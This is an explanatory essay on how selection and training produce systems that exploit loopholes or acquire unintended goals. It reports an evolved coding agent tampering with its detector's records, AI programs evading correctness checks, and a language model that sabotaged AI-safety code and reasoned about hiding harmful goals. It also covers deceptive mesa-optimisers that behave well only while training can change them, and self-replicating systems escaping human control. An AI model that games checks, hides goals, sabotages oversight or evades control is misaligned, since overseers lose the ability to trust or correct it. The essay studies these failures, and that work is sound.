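An evolutionary search tends to find the high-scoring solutions that are easiest to reach. For example, falling over takes less coordination than jumping. This tendency can also lead to good designs. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive toward a light and expected a classic design that steers with small turns. Many of the robots spun toward the light instead. Far more control settings produced spinning than careful steering, and the spinning robots also coped better with high speeds and differences in hardware.

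A small calculation shows how selection can favour error. Suppose a candidate's score is its true value, meaning how well it serves the purpose, plus an independent error. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If a candidate scores 3, its true value and its error are equally likely to account for any given share of that score, so each contributes 1.5 on average. More generally,

expected true value = score × (variance of true value) / (variance of true value + variance of error)

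The winner is therefore worse than its score suggests, but harder selection still helps. A candidate that scores 6 has an expected true value of 3.

A loophole creates a different kind of error, in which most candidates gain nothing and a few gain an enormous amount. This kind of error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. One example is the error curve (2/π)/(1 + x²)², which also has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The table compares the two kinds of error, with true value following the same bell curve in both.

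| Score | Expected true value, bell-curve error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, a candidate that scores 10 is on average worse than one that scores 3. About one candidate in 5,000 has an error above 10, while a true value above 10 is so rare that no search would ever find one, so a score of 10 almost certainly comes from a large error. As a developer tries more candidates, the winning score keeps rising, but the winner's expected true value eventually falls back toward that of a random candidate.

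The calculation assumes that errors are unrelated to true value. The sorting program was a worse case, because a program that throws away its input has no value. The calculation also covers only one round of selection. In evolution, luck in one noisy test isn't inherited, but a way of exploiting a loophole is, and the descendants that inherit it can spread through the population and get better at it.

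### Language models as programmers and judges

Similar failures have appeared in systems that use language models to vary or judge candidates. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes coding agents that rewrite their own code. Each agent is a program built around a language model that stays fixed. The system tests every new agent on programming problems and keeps a growing archive of them. It picks parents from the archive, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%.

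Most of this improvement seems to be real. The best agent from that run also solved 28.9% of the problems in Polyglot, a benchmark that was not used to select it, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. Testing on a second benchmark is useful because an exploit specific to one scoring program is unlikely to work on another.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve a fix for a fault in the language model. When its input was very long, the model sometimes reported that it had run a tool and that all the tests had passed, when it had run nothing. The score depended on a program that looked for signs of these false reports. One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had violated its instructions by tampering with the records the program relied on, and the fault remained. Another agent reduced the fault without tampering and scored 1.67.

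The agents could not see the detector's code, and Zhang and colleagues found that such hacking happened more often when they could see it. In the toy genetic algorithm, mutations are random and can find a loophole only by chance. A language model that proposes changes can read the scoring code, if it has access, and aim at the loophole directly. However, the system saved every modification as readable code, so the researchers could see exactly how the agent had got its perfect score.

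Sakana AI had a more public failure in February 2025 with its AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves fast programs for graphics chips. Soon after the company announced large speed-ups, outside users found that some of the programs were not doing the required work. Sakana acknowledged that these programs had exploited a flaw in the scoring code that let them avoid the check for correct answers.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI models replaced Picbreeder's human visitors. The models chose which pictures to breed, titled them and rated them. Giving the models up to 1,000 different personalities made the collection more varied with no apparent loss of quality, according to the researchers' automatic measures, but noisy, nondescript pictures spread through it. The researchers call some of these pictures "potentially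 adversarial", which suggests that a picture can appeal to a model for reasons a person would not recognise.

This shows how little a measure can capture, though it isn't quite reward hacking, because nobody was selecting pictures on those measures. The standard version with AI judges scored 0.614 for visual variety, and choosing at random scored 0.612. Earle and colleagues also thought the human collection was plainly more evocative than anything the models produced.

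AI judges weaken the premise that people know the objective function. When a neural network does the scoring, people know the instructions they gave it, but the scores also depend on the network's internals, so the objective is as opaque as the systems being selected.

### Whether evolution strategies hack less

Qiu and colleagues claim that evolution strategies (ES) are less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning, and they list this among the advantages of ES. Most of the examples in this section come from evolution, which might suggest the opposite.

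They tested this by training a Qwen model with seven billion weights to give short answers. For each question they stored the shortest correct answer, and the reward was minus the difference in length between the model's answer and the stored one. If the question is "What is the capital of France?", then "Paris" earns 0 and "The capital of France is Paris." earns −26. But "Tokyo" and any other five-character string also earn 0, because the reward depends only on length. Anyone who reads this objective can see how a model might hack it.

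Qiu and colleagues compared ES with the reinforcement learning method GRPO. The training set had only two questions, a sum and a question about whether penguins can fly. Both methods generated 30 answers per question in each of 1,000 rounds. The model then answered each of the eight test questions 20 times, and the researchers repeated every setting four times.

They also measured KL divergence, which shows how far a model's answers have moved from the original model's. GRPO can include a penalty for this divergence, which discourages large changes in behaviour. ES had no such penalty.

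| Method and setting | Mean reward | KL divergence | Hacking seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO, penalty 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, noise 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, noise 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

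(The rewards here must be on a rescaled version of the formula, which never rises above zero. The number after ± is the standard deviation across runs.)

With little or no penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. A larger penalty stopped this. ES never produced such strings at any setting, and its results varied much less from run to run. The averages in the first two rows exclude the runs that hacked the reward, so they make GRPO look more reliable than it was.

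Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. First, GRPO explores by choosing each piece of an answer partly at random, which gives it many chances to find a symbol that happens to raise the reward. Second, ES tries out whole sets of weights and rewards a region of them rather than a single point. If a hack works only for one precise set of weights, the noisy copies around it will score badly and ES will move elsewhere. The same smoothing made ES settle in the hole at the top of the hill in the earlier experiment. Qiu and colleagues call their broader account of why the methods differ a hypothesis and say that it still needs direct evidence.

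The evidence for the claim is thin. Qiu and colleagues ran ES four times at each of three noise levels and saw no hacking, but 12 runs without hacking are compatible with a true hacking rate of up to about 22%. They tested only one model, one reward and two training questions. They measured reward and divergence rather than whether the answers were right, although they say that low divergence goes with good answers. They also have an interest in the result, because most of them work at Cognizant AI Lab and the paper promotes ES as an alternative to reinforcement learning. The later comparisons of ES and GRPO by Hoy, Ba and their colleagues did not test for reward hacking.

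ES does not always resist hacking. Lehman and colleagues report that a team at the University of Freiburg used a simple form of ES to train a network to play the Atari game Q\*bert. The network found a sequence of moves after which the game failed to advance to the next level and kept awarding points. This raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Smoothing may filter out hacks that fail when the weights change slightly, but it offers no protection against a loophole that still works after such changes.

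### Rewarding machines for human happiness

A well-known dispute about misread objectives concerns a system that the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed but nobody has built. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) argued that laws could not control machines far more intelligent than people, because laws are ambiguous and such a machine could look for loopholes like a brilliant lawyer. Hibbard proposed giving the machines something like love instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned recognition into more powerful machines as their reward.

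Hibbard recognised that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he wanted it to value each person individually, as a mother values each of her children.

Yudkowsky used the proposal as an example of technical failure in his chapter on AI and global risk. In his scenario, a neural network trained to recognise smiling human faces also classifies a tiny picture of a smiley face as one. A powerful enough machine with this network as its reward might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this scenario contradictory because it assumes that the machine is clever enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a smiley face from a person.

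Yudkowsky's 2006 email, *Re: Two draft papers*, argues that intelligence doesn't prevent this. The machine might know that its makers didn't mean tiny smiley faces, but it isn't built to pursue what they meant. The machine is its code rather than a separate reader asked to correct that code, so it has no other standard by which the result would look foolish.

Hibbard never accepted the example, but he eventually withdrew the proposal. By 2008 he had replaced happiness with long-term life satisfaction. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) concedes that a machine with this reward would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He notes that Marcus Hutter in 2005 and Daniel Dewey in 2011 had described the general problem, and calls the argument about smiley faces moot. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) describe a similar failure, in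 which a machine told to satisfy people's preferences changes their brains to give them preferences that are easier to satisfy.

Hibbard was right that better training could rule out the smiley-face mistake, and nobody can know what a hypothetical network would have learned. But the error he later admitted doesn't depend on the machine misrecognizing anything. A machine could measure life satisfaction perfectly and still raise it by altering people. The objective was short and public, Hibbard had looked for dangers in it, and a determined critic had attacked it, yet he took eleven years to acknowledge a flaw he considered fatal.

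### Repairing an objective after it fails

A defender of the objective-first argument can reply that people control the scoring rule, so when it fails they can at least change it and run the search again, without having to explain the failed system's internals. This often works. Karl Sims, who pioneered evolved virtual creatures, found that his walkers had evolved into tall bodies that fell over. He let each creature settle before scoring began, so that falling earned nothing. The GenProg researchers also eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour.

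Repairs can take several attempts, as Krcah and Ofria found. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms to score the arrangements. Evolution put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model, but the next search exploited another gap and broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

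Someone also has to notice the failure. Marc Schoenauer and his colleagues evolved maps of underground rock from the echoes of explosions, using a standard measure from geology as the score. They were delighted with the high scores until an expert told them that anyone with even slight experience of seismic data would reject the maps. Players had missed the Q\*bert bug for decades.

Even a good inspector may not be enough if the search then keeps only the highest-scoring candidates. Suppose a search produces 10,000 candidates, and 100 of them exploit a loophole and outscore all the rest. An inspector who catches 90% of the exploits leaves ten, and one of those ten still has the highest score. If the search continues, that candidate's descendants are likely to inherit whatever made its exploit hard to spot.

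Some failures become visible only when it is too late to repair the objective. Yudkowsky argues in his email that Hibbard's machine would have failed this way. While the machine is weak, it can't make tiny smiley faces in bulk, so nobody gets a chance to teach it that they don't count. Once it is powerful enough to make them, people's frowns carry little weight against so many smiles. This scenario depends on a machine too powerful for people to stop, but a failure can also appear too late in more ordinary circumstances. If the bank scored programs by how few borrowers defaulted in the first year, evolution might favour programs that offer loans with tiny payments at first and ruinous ones later. The bank could correct the scoring rule in the third year, but it would already have lent the money.

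## Systems whose goals differ from the objective that shaped them

Suppose the bank finally gets its scoring rule right. The rule scores each candidate program on whether borrowers repay over the whole life of the loan, subtracts points for unequal treatment of matched applicants, and leaves no loophole. The selected program may still pursue a different goal once it is in use, because its score only reflects what happened in the situations that training included. If two programs with different goals behave the same way in all of those situations, they get the same score, and selection can't separate them.

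Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a system learns a goal that matched the intended one only during training, then competently pursues it in new situations. Unlike a system that hacks its reward, such a system scores badly on its training objective as soon as the situation changes.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, against a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" worked equally well as goals.

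The researchers then put the coin in random places. The trained agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Varied training helps a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and the agent could then find coins anywhere in a level.

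These agents learned by gradient descent, but the problem comes from the scores, so it also affects evolution. Evolution may even need more varied levels than gradient descent does. Suppose an evolutionary algorithm scores each candidate on 50 levels, and 2% of all levels have a misplaced coin. About 36% of candidates (0.98^50) would meet none of these levels, so their scores would not depend on which of the two goals they have.

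Knowing what to vary is also hard. In one maze, the reward was a piece of cheese that always lay in the upper right corner, and the agent learned to go to that corner. Moving the cheese around near the corner during training reduced the problem, but the agent kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in the score had favoured colour over shape.

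*CoinRun* (2023) tries a different remedy, in which the agent keeps learning in levels with misplaced coins but gets no reward information there, and reports that this recovered the intended goal. People still have to supply the new situations, but they don't have to score them.

### Which wrong goal?

The researchers' best guess was that the agent had learned to go right, but it might have learned to go to the wall instead. To test this, they made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

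The agent also had a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that acts. The critic gave its highest values to positions just left of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. So the critic and the acting part had each learned a different substitute for the coin. Someone who had examined only the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. *Reward Function Design* relates goal misgeneralisation to the critic, whose learned estimates drift away from the true reward outside training, but in this agent the acting part didn't follow the critic either.

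Langosco and colleagues propose a test to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill, since an incompetent agent would also miss the coin. They compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal, averaged over many possible goals, with how probable the path would be if the agent were following arbitrary rules. If the first probability is larger and the agent earns little reward, they count the behaviour as goal misgeneralisation.

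In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a route and got lost when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger systems.

Langosco and colleagues expect wrong goals to be easier to learn than the right one, because they depend on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. In one experiment, an agent earned points for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

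### Food, sex and inclusive fitness

People often cite humans as the main example of such a mismatch. Natural selection favours genes that raise inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the copies of a person's genes added by having children and by helping relatives. A person shares half their genes with a child and a quarter with a niece or nephew, so helping a sister raise two extra children adds as much to fitness as having one more child.

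Hardly anyone tries to have as many descendants as possible. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark, 2014) describes human preferences as shortcuts that worked fairly well where people evolved. Selection produced a desire for sex and a taste for sweet food, but people now use contraception and drink diet soda. It did not produce a desire to donate sperm or eggs, although donating would be a highly efficient way to have descendants.

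People have long argued about this example, partly because they use it to support different claims. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* separates two of them. The modest claim, which is hard to deny, is that people aren't literally optimising for genetic fitness and regularly give some of it up for other things. The stronger claim, which doesn't follow from the first, is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

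*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* replies that human intelligence has been an enormous success by evolution's measure. It cites the billions of people alive today and the absence of ruins from earlier intelligent species that lost interest in reproducing. However, selection favours genes that become more common than their rivals, whether the population grows or shrinks, so population size isn't quite the right measure.

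*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* includes the argument that genes have copied themselves very well without needing to make people care about copying them. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that fitness only measures how strongly selection acts, and that if the comparison with evolution holds, AIs should be more likely to do what they were selected for.

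These replies show that a creature can serve an objective well without having it as a goal. The fig wasps whose sex ratios roughly follow Hamilton's formula, for instance, have no notion of fitness. But the replies don't show that we can rely on this. Selection favoured the desire for sex because it led to reproduction, and contraception let people satisfy that desire without reproducing. Anyone relying on the desire to produce children would have needed to predict contraception.

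### Systems that search for themselves

Humans were able to invent contraception because they can think of new ways to get what they want, an ability wasps lack. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, ask when training will produce a system with this ability.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible actions or plans for those that score well by some standard it represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything. Deep Blue is an optimiser, while Robby is not, because it only looks up its next action. Behaviour alone can't settle whether a system is an optimiser, because that depends on its internals.

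When training produces an optimiser, the resulting system searches for actions that score well by its own standard, which Hubinger and colleagues call its mesa-objective. Programmers choose the objective function that the training process uses to search for a good system, but they can't directly choose the mesa-objective. Training only requires that the system's actions score well on the objective function in the training situations.

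Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of why training might favour such systems. Suppose training can spend a total effort of P, and the system will face N kinds of situation that each need a different response. Training can prepare a response to each kind, or it can build a system that puts an effort of x into finding its own response on the spot. Building that system costs f(x). The effort behind each response is then

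(P − f(x)) / N + x

The system's own effort counts in full in every situation, while training effort is split among all of them. As an invented example, let P = 10,000 and f(x) = x².

| Kinds of situation | Best value of x | Effort per response, no internal search | Effort per response, best internal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 500 | 505 |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 125 |
| 200 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

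Internal search hardly helps when a system faces 20 kinds of situation, but when it faces 200, the best strategy is to devote all resources to that search. This may be why natural selection could give plants fixed responses, while humans need to plan.

Simplicity is a second pressure, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that rewarding short descriptions will favour learned optimisers. For example, a search procedure that can solve every maze may be shorter than a list of turns that solves only one. This complicates the advice from evolved networks, where penalising connections made the internals tidier. Penalising long running times should discourage learned optimisers, but any that still appear are then more likely to rely on substitutes for the objective that take less computation.

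Biological evolution may favour compact designs more strongly than most AI training does, because selection acts on DNA, which is far too short to specify every connection in a brain. An evolutionary algorithm has a similar limit if it evolves compact instructions for growing a network, but not if it changes the network's weights directly.

Hubinger and colleagues consider a system that understands the training objective, but pursues it only as a means to its own ends, to be among the most dangerous cases. Such a system would behave well while training could still change it. Ofria's digital organisms also behaved differently when tested, but selection had shaped that response over many generations, whereas such a system could work out for itself that it was being tested.

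All of this was theory in 2019, when Hubinger and colleagues said that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous learned optimisers and that nobody had a definition precise enough to check a given network easily. They offered human evolution as an evocative analogy but did not expect it to survive close scrutiny. *Institutional AI* (2026) repeats the arguments from compression and planning and concludes that learned optimisers are likely in capable systems. The CoinRun agent is not evidence for or against that conclusion because, as Langosco and colleagues point out, a system can have a misgeneralised goal without performing any internal search.

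### The best goal for a limited agent

Experiments by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg show that successful selection can also produce the wrong goal, which so far has looked like a failure of training.

The researchers gave each agent a built-in reward to learn from during its lifetime. They judged each agent by a separate measure, its fitness, and searched for the built-in reward that led to the highest fitness, the obvious candidate being fitness itself.

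*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes an experiment in which an agent moves around a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of another. The agent can see a worm only when they are on the same square. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

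The possible rewards combined eating with novelty, which meant taking an action the agent had not recently taken in the same square. The novelty part was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that square. Repeating an action from the previous step earned no novelty reward, and repeating one from ten steps ago earned 0.9.

| Built-in reward | Average worms eaten |
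|---|---|
| Eating only (the same as fitness) | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so the agent moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating × 0.147 + novelty × 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating worms ate almost none, and did far worse than one that received no reward. This happened because the agent plans using a model of its world that it learns from experience, and the model doesn't record where the agent has already looked. If the agent once found a worm somewhere, the model keeps predicting worms there, and the agent gets stuck. A reward for novelty keeps it moving between the corridors, where the worms are.

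Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this explanation by removing the agent's limits. The novelty-seeking agent ate at about 65% of the rate of an agent that kept track of where it had looked. In another version, the agent could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The novelty reward helped agents with short planning horizons. Once agents could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, rewarding only eating worked as well as any other reward.

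A goal that differs from fitness also has to differ in the right way. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) put an agent in a world with food in one place and water in another. Only eating raised its fitness, but it could not eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 built-in rewards, and every one that beat the best fitness-based reward included a penalty for thirst. The penalty helped only within a narrow range. If it was too large, the agent drank so much that it didn't eat enough.

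Singh and colleagues compare this with an argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who say that a creature that fully understood how the world works would do best to care only about the number of its descendants, but one without that understanding does better if it also values eating and sex for their own sake. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with the example of a child who, if descendants were all that mattered to them, would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later.

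The agents in these experiments were tiny, and the researchers chose which rewards the search could consider. They compared these rewards by systematic search rather than with an evolutionary algorithm, but the result doesn't depend on the search method. Any process that selects learners by their fitness will favour rewards that raise fitness, and for a limited learner these may be very different from fitness itself.

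This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to infer a learner's goals from its objective function. Still, someone who knew the agent's limits and environment could have guessed that it would need a reason to explore. The experiments give no reason to think that a learner would drop its substitute goals as it became more capable. People, for example, now understand genetics quite well and still care more about food than about copying their genes.

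### Evolving a behaviour and evolving a learner

Singh's agents resemble humans in that selection acted on their rewards, and their behaviour came from what they learned afterwards. Other evolved systems do not learn. Selection sets Robby's rules or a network's weights, which stay fixed in use.

If a system's weights are fixed, people use the same system they tested. It can still have a misgeneralised goal, as the CoinRun agent did, but its response to a given situation won't change with experience. A system that keeps learning may later respond differently to the same situation. Suppose the bank evolved a loan program that keeps adjusting itself, with a built-in reward for each customer who makes the first three payments. The program learns faster from this reward than it would from full repayment, because the reward arrives much sooner. If brokers later begin to cover the first three payments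 for their clients, the program will learn to lend to those clients, and no test of the original version would have shown this.

A learner is easier to inspect in one respect. The reward that Singh's search found consists of two numbers, and a person can read them and predict that the agent will wander, whereas the agent's learned behaviour is much harder to summarise.

The distinction also helps with objections to using evolution as a model of AI training. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes says the analogy requires an outer process that searches for an inner algorithm and does most of the design work itself. The inner algorithm must then be the intelligent system without further help from the outer process. He doubts that people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, in a way that meets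 all these conditions.

Byrnes prefers to compare the human genome to the code that engineers write for training an AI. A person's lifetime of learning corresponds to training, and natural selection corresponds to the engineers. He argues that people invented every well-known learning algorithm themselves. Learning algorithms are poor targets for a blind search because they rest on a few simple principles that people can understand, and they take a lot of compute to run. Such a search suits image classifiers better, since they are hugely complicated and take little compute to run.

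This argument is about what people will build, so it hardly applies to systems that people have already evolved. Robby meets every condition except intelligence. An evolved learner would too, if it could acquire its abilities without further evolution. Byrnes also expects the goals of AI systems to pose difficult problems either way. His objection makes evolution a less useful guide to how most AI will develop, but it gives no reason to trust an evolved system's goals.

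Quintin Pope makes a different objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly increase, as human abilities did with the rise of culture. Pope argues that human abilities jumped because culture removed a bottleneck that AI training doesn't have. When an animal dies, what it learned is lost, and only its genes carry information forward. Culture let humans pass on what they had learned as well.

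In some evolutionary training, each generation of learners inherits only a built-in reward and learning rule, so whatever the parents learned is lost. Letting learners leave notes for their successors could make a large difference there. Systems with fixed weights have no lifetime learning to lose, so the comparison with human evolution hardly applies to them. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one episode in human history is no reason to stop citing evolution as evidence for anything. That seems right, but Pope's explanation does show which systems the episode is evidence about.

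According to a summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope also argues that evolution had no way to make early humans value inclusive genetic fitness because they had no concept of it. The same holds for a network that evolves from random weights, which begins with no concepts. But a language model that developers fine-tune with evolution strategies has already learned from human writing what honesty and fairness are, so training could in principle attach its goals to these concepts. Training might not do so, because many other concepts are also available.

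### Finding a goal nobody intended

Langosco and colleagues found the CoinRun agent's goal by moving the coin. The test worked because they already suspected what the agent had learned. Such tests are harder to design when nobody knows which goals to test for.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) taught a language model at Anthropic that reward models have 52 particular errors, all of them invented. Reward models are networks that stand in for human raters and score a language model's answers during training. One supposed error was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. The researchers then trained the language model to exploit most of the errors. It also began to exploit others on the list that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests that it had acquired a general goal of getting high scores from reward models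 rather than a set of separate habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal such a goal when asked.

Four teams who knew nothing about the hidden objective had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams received the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. Their methods included searching the data, trying unusual prompts, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features that a person can often interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed.

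This experiment is some of the best evidence that access to more than behaviour helps people find a hidden goal. But the successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data. The training data contained documents describing the invented errors, and a team that found those documents had most of the answer. The experiment is therefore as much evidence for the value of knowing the whole training process as for the value of knowing the internals. It also involved only four teams and one model, whose goal the researchers had planted.

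A larger test in 2026, *AuditBench*, found less benefit from examining internals. Researchers planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in 56 language models and gave an AI investigator different tools for finding them. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used another model to generate many varied prompts. A better investigator might get more out of the internal tools. It is also unclear whether a goal that arises by itself would be as easy to bring out as a planted one.

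MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied goals that nobody had planted directly, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a language model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where it could cheat in those ways. For example, it could make a program exit early with a signal that means success.

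The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. When they asked about its goals, about half of its answers included reasoning about how to hide harmful ones. The researchers had made cheating unusually likely, so these figures are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training. The results show that a loophole in the objective can change a system's behaviour even in situations where the loophole doesn't apply.

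In one variation, researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated almost every time it could, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The scoring rule and the behaviour that earned the reward were the same in both cases, so no one could have predicted the difference from the objective function alone.

The researchers also tried to repair the misbehaving model with standard safety training, which rewards good answers in conversation. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversations like those in the training, but it still misbehaved when working alone on longer tasks. A tester who only chatted with it would have thought the repair had worked.

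## Selection with no written objective

The objective-first argument applies only if someone wrote the scoring rule. But some things become common just because they get copied more than their rivals.

AI systems could spread in the same way. Suppose the bank stops evolving its own loan program and lets each branch rent one from outside vendors. Branch managers tend to renew the programs that cause them the least trouble, and the vendors build new versions from the ones that sell. After a few years, most branches might be running programs that reject the applicants who are least likely to complain. No vendor scored programs on complaints, so an auditor could not discover this pattern by asking for the scoring rule.

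### The conditions for natural selection

In 1970, Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Individuals in a population vary, some kinds leave more descendants than others, and offspring tend to resemble their parents. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that these conditions don't require DNA and don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dog breeding can meet them, as natural selection in the wild does. Copying has to be accurate but not perfect. Most computer viruses, for example, copy themselves without mutation, so some spread further than others but none adapts.

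A population can also meet the conditions for Darwinian evolution only loosely. AI companies borrow from each other's products, so a new model may inherit traits from many older ones, and engineers often make large, planned changes instead of small random ones. Boudry and Friederich think these features make AI development less like textbook Darwinian evolution. AI development can still make a trait common even if nobody asked for it.

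### How a trait spreads when nobody chose it

In the early 1970s, George Price published an equation for the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is the value of the trait in each variant, w is the number of copies the variant leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages. It is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more copies. In the second term, Δz is the difference in the trait between a variant's copies and the variant, and E means the average over all variants.

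Suppose half of all variants of an AI assistant flatter their users. People recommend these a little more often, so each leaves 1.2 copies in the next round, while each of the others leaves one. Let w be the number of copies a variant leaves, and let z be 1 if it flatters and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of z is the share of flatterers. The average of w is 1.1 and the average of w × z is 0.6, so the covariance is 0.6 − 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Dividing by 1.1 gives 0.045. If copies behave exactly like their originals, the second term of the Price equation is zero. The share of flatterers therefore rises from 50% to 54.5% in one round, although nobody chose this. At the same rates, it reaches 86% after ten rounds and 97% after 20.

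The second term covers changes during copying. If the developer retrains a tenth of the new flattering copies so that they stop flattering, this term is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1) / 1.1 = −0.055, and the share falls to 49.1%. Retraining one in twelve of them would hold the share at 50%. A developer who notices the trait may therefore be able to stop it from spreading with fairly little effort.

### Breeders and ecosystems

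The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made an early case for worry in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). As Boudry and Friederich summarise it, he argues that AI development in a competitive economy meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. He expects companies and governments to adopt whichever agents work best against their rivals, and he expects these agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by morals. In nature, altruism evolves mainly between relatives or between creatures that can return favours. Hendrycks doubts that either relationship will hold between people and much more capable machines.

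In *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels distinguish between breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. A genetic algorithm on a company's own computers is a breeder scenario, and so was Picbreeder, because its visitors chose the parents.

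Müller and colleagues argue that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple systems. One of their examples is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. It produced parasites, and then parasites of parasites, although no one had rewarded parasitism.

They also give two reasons why breeders might lose control of AI systems. The first is that developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system escape control, whereas farmers bred animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which don't affect a farmer's ability to control an animal's reproduction. The second is that imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

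Deleting copies of a self-replicating system can quickly select for copies that survive deletion. Suppose a clean-up program deletes 99% of ordinary copies in each round, but only half the copies of a variant that starts as one in 10,000. If the survivors of both kinds then multiply at the same rate, the variant's share rises to 0.5% after one round, 20% after two and 93% after three. The program works very well at first but soon has little control over the population.

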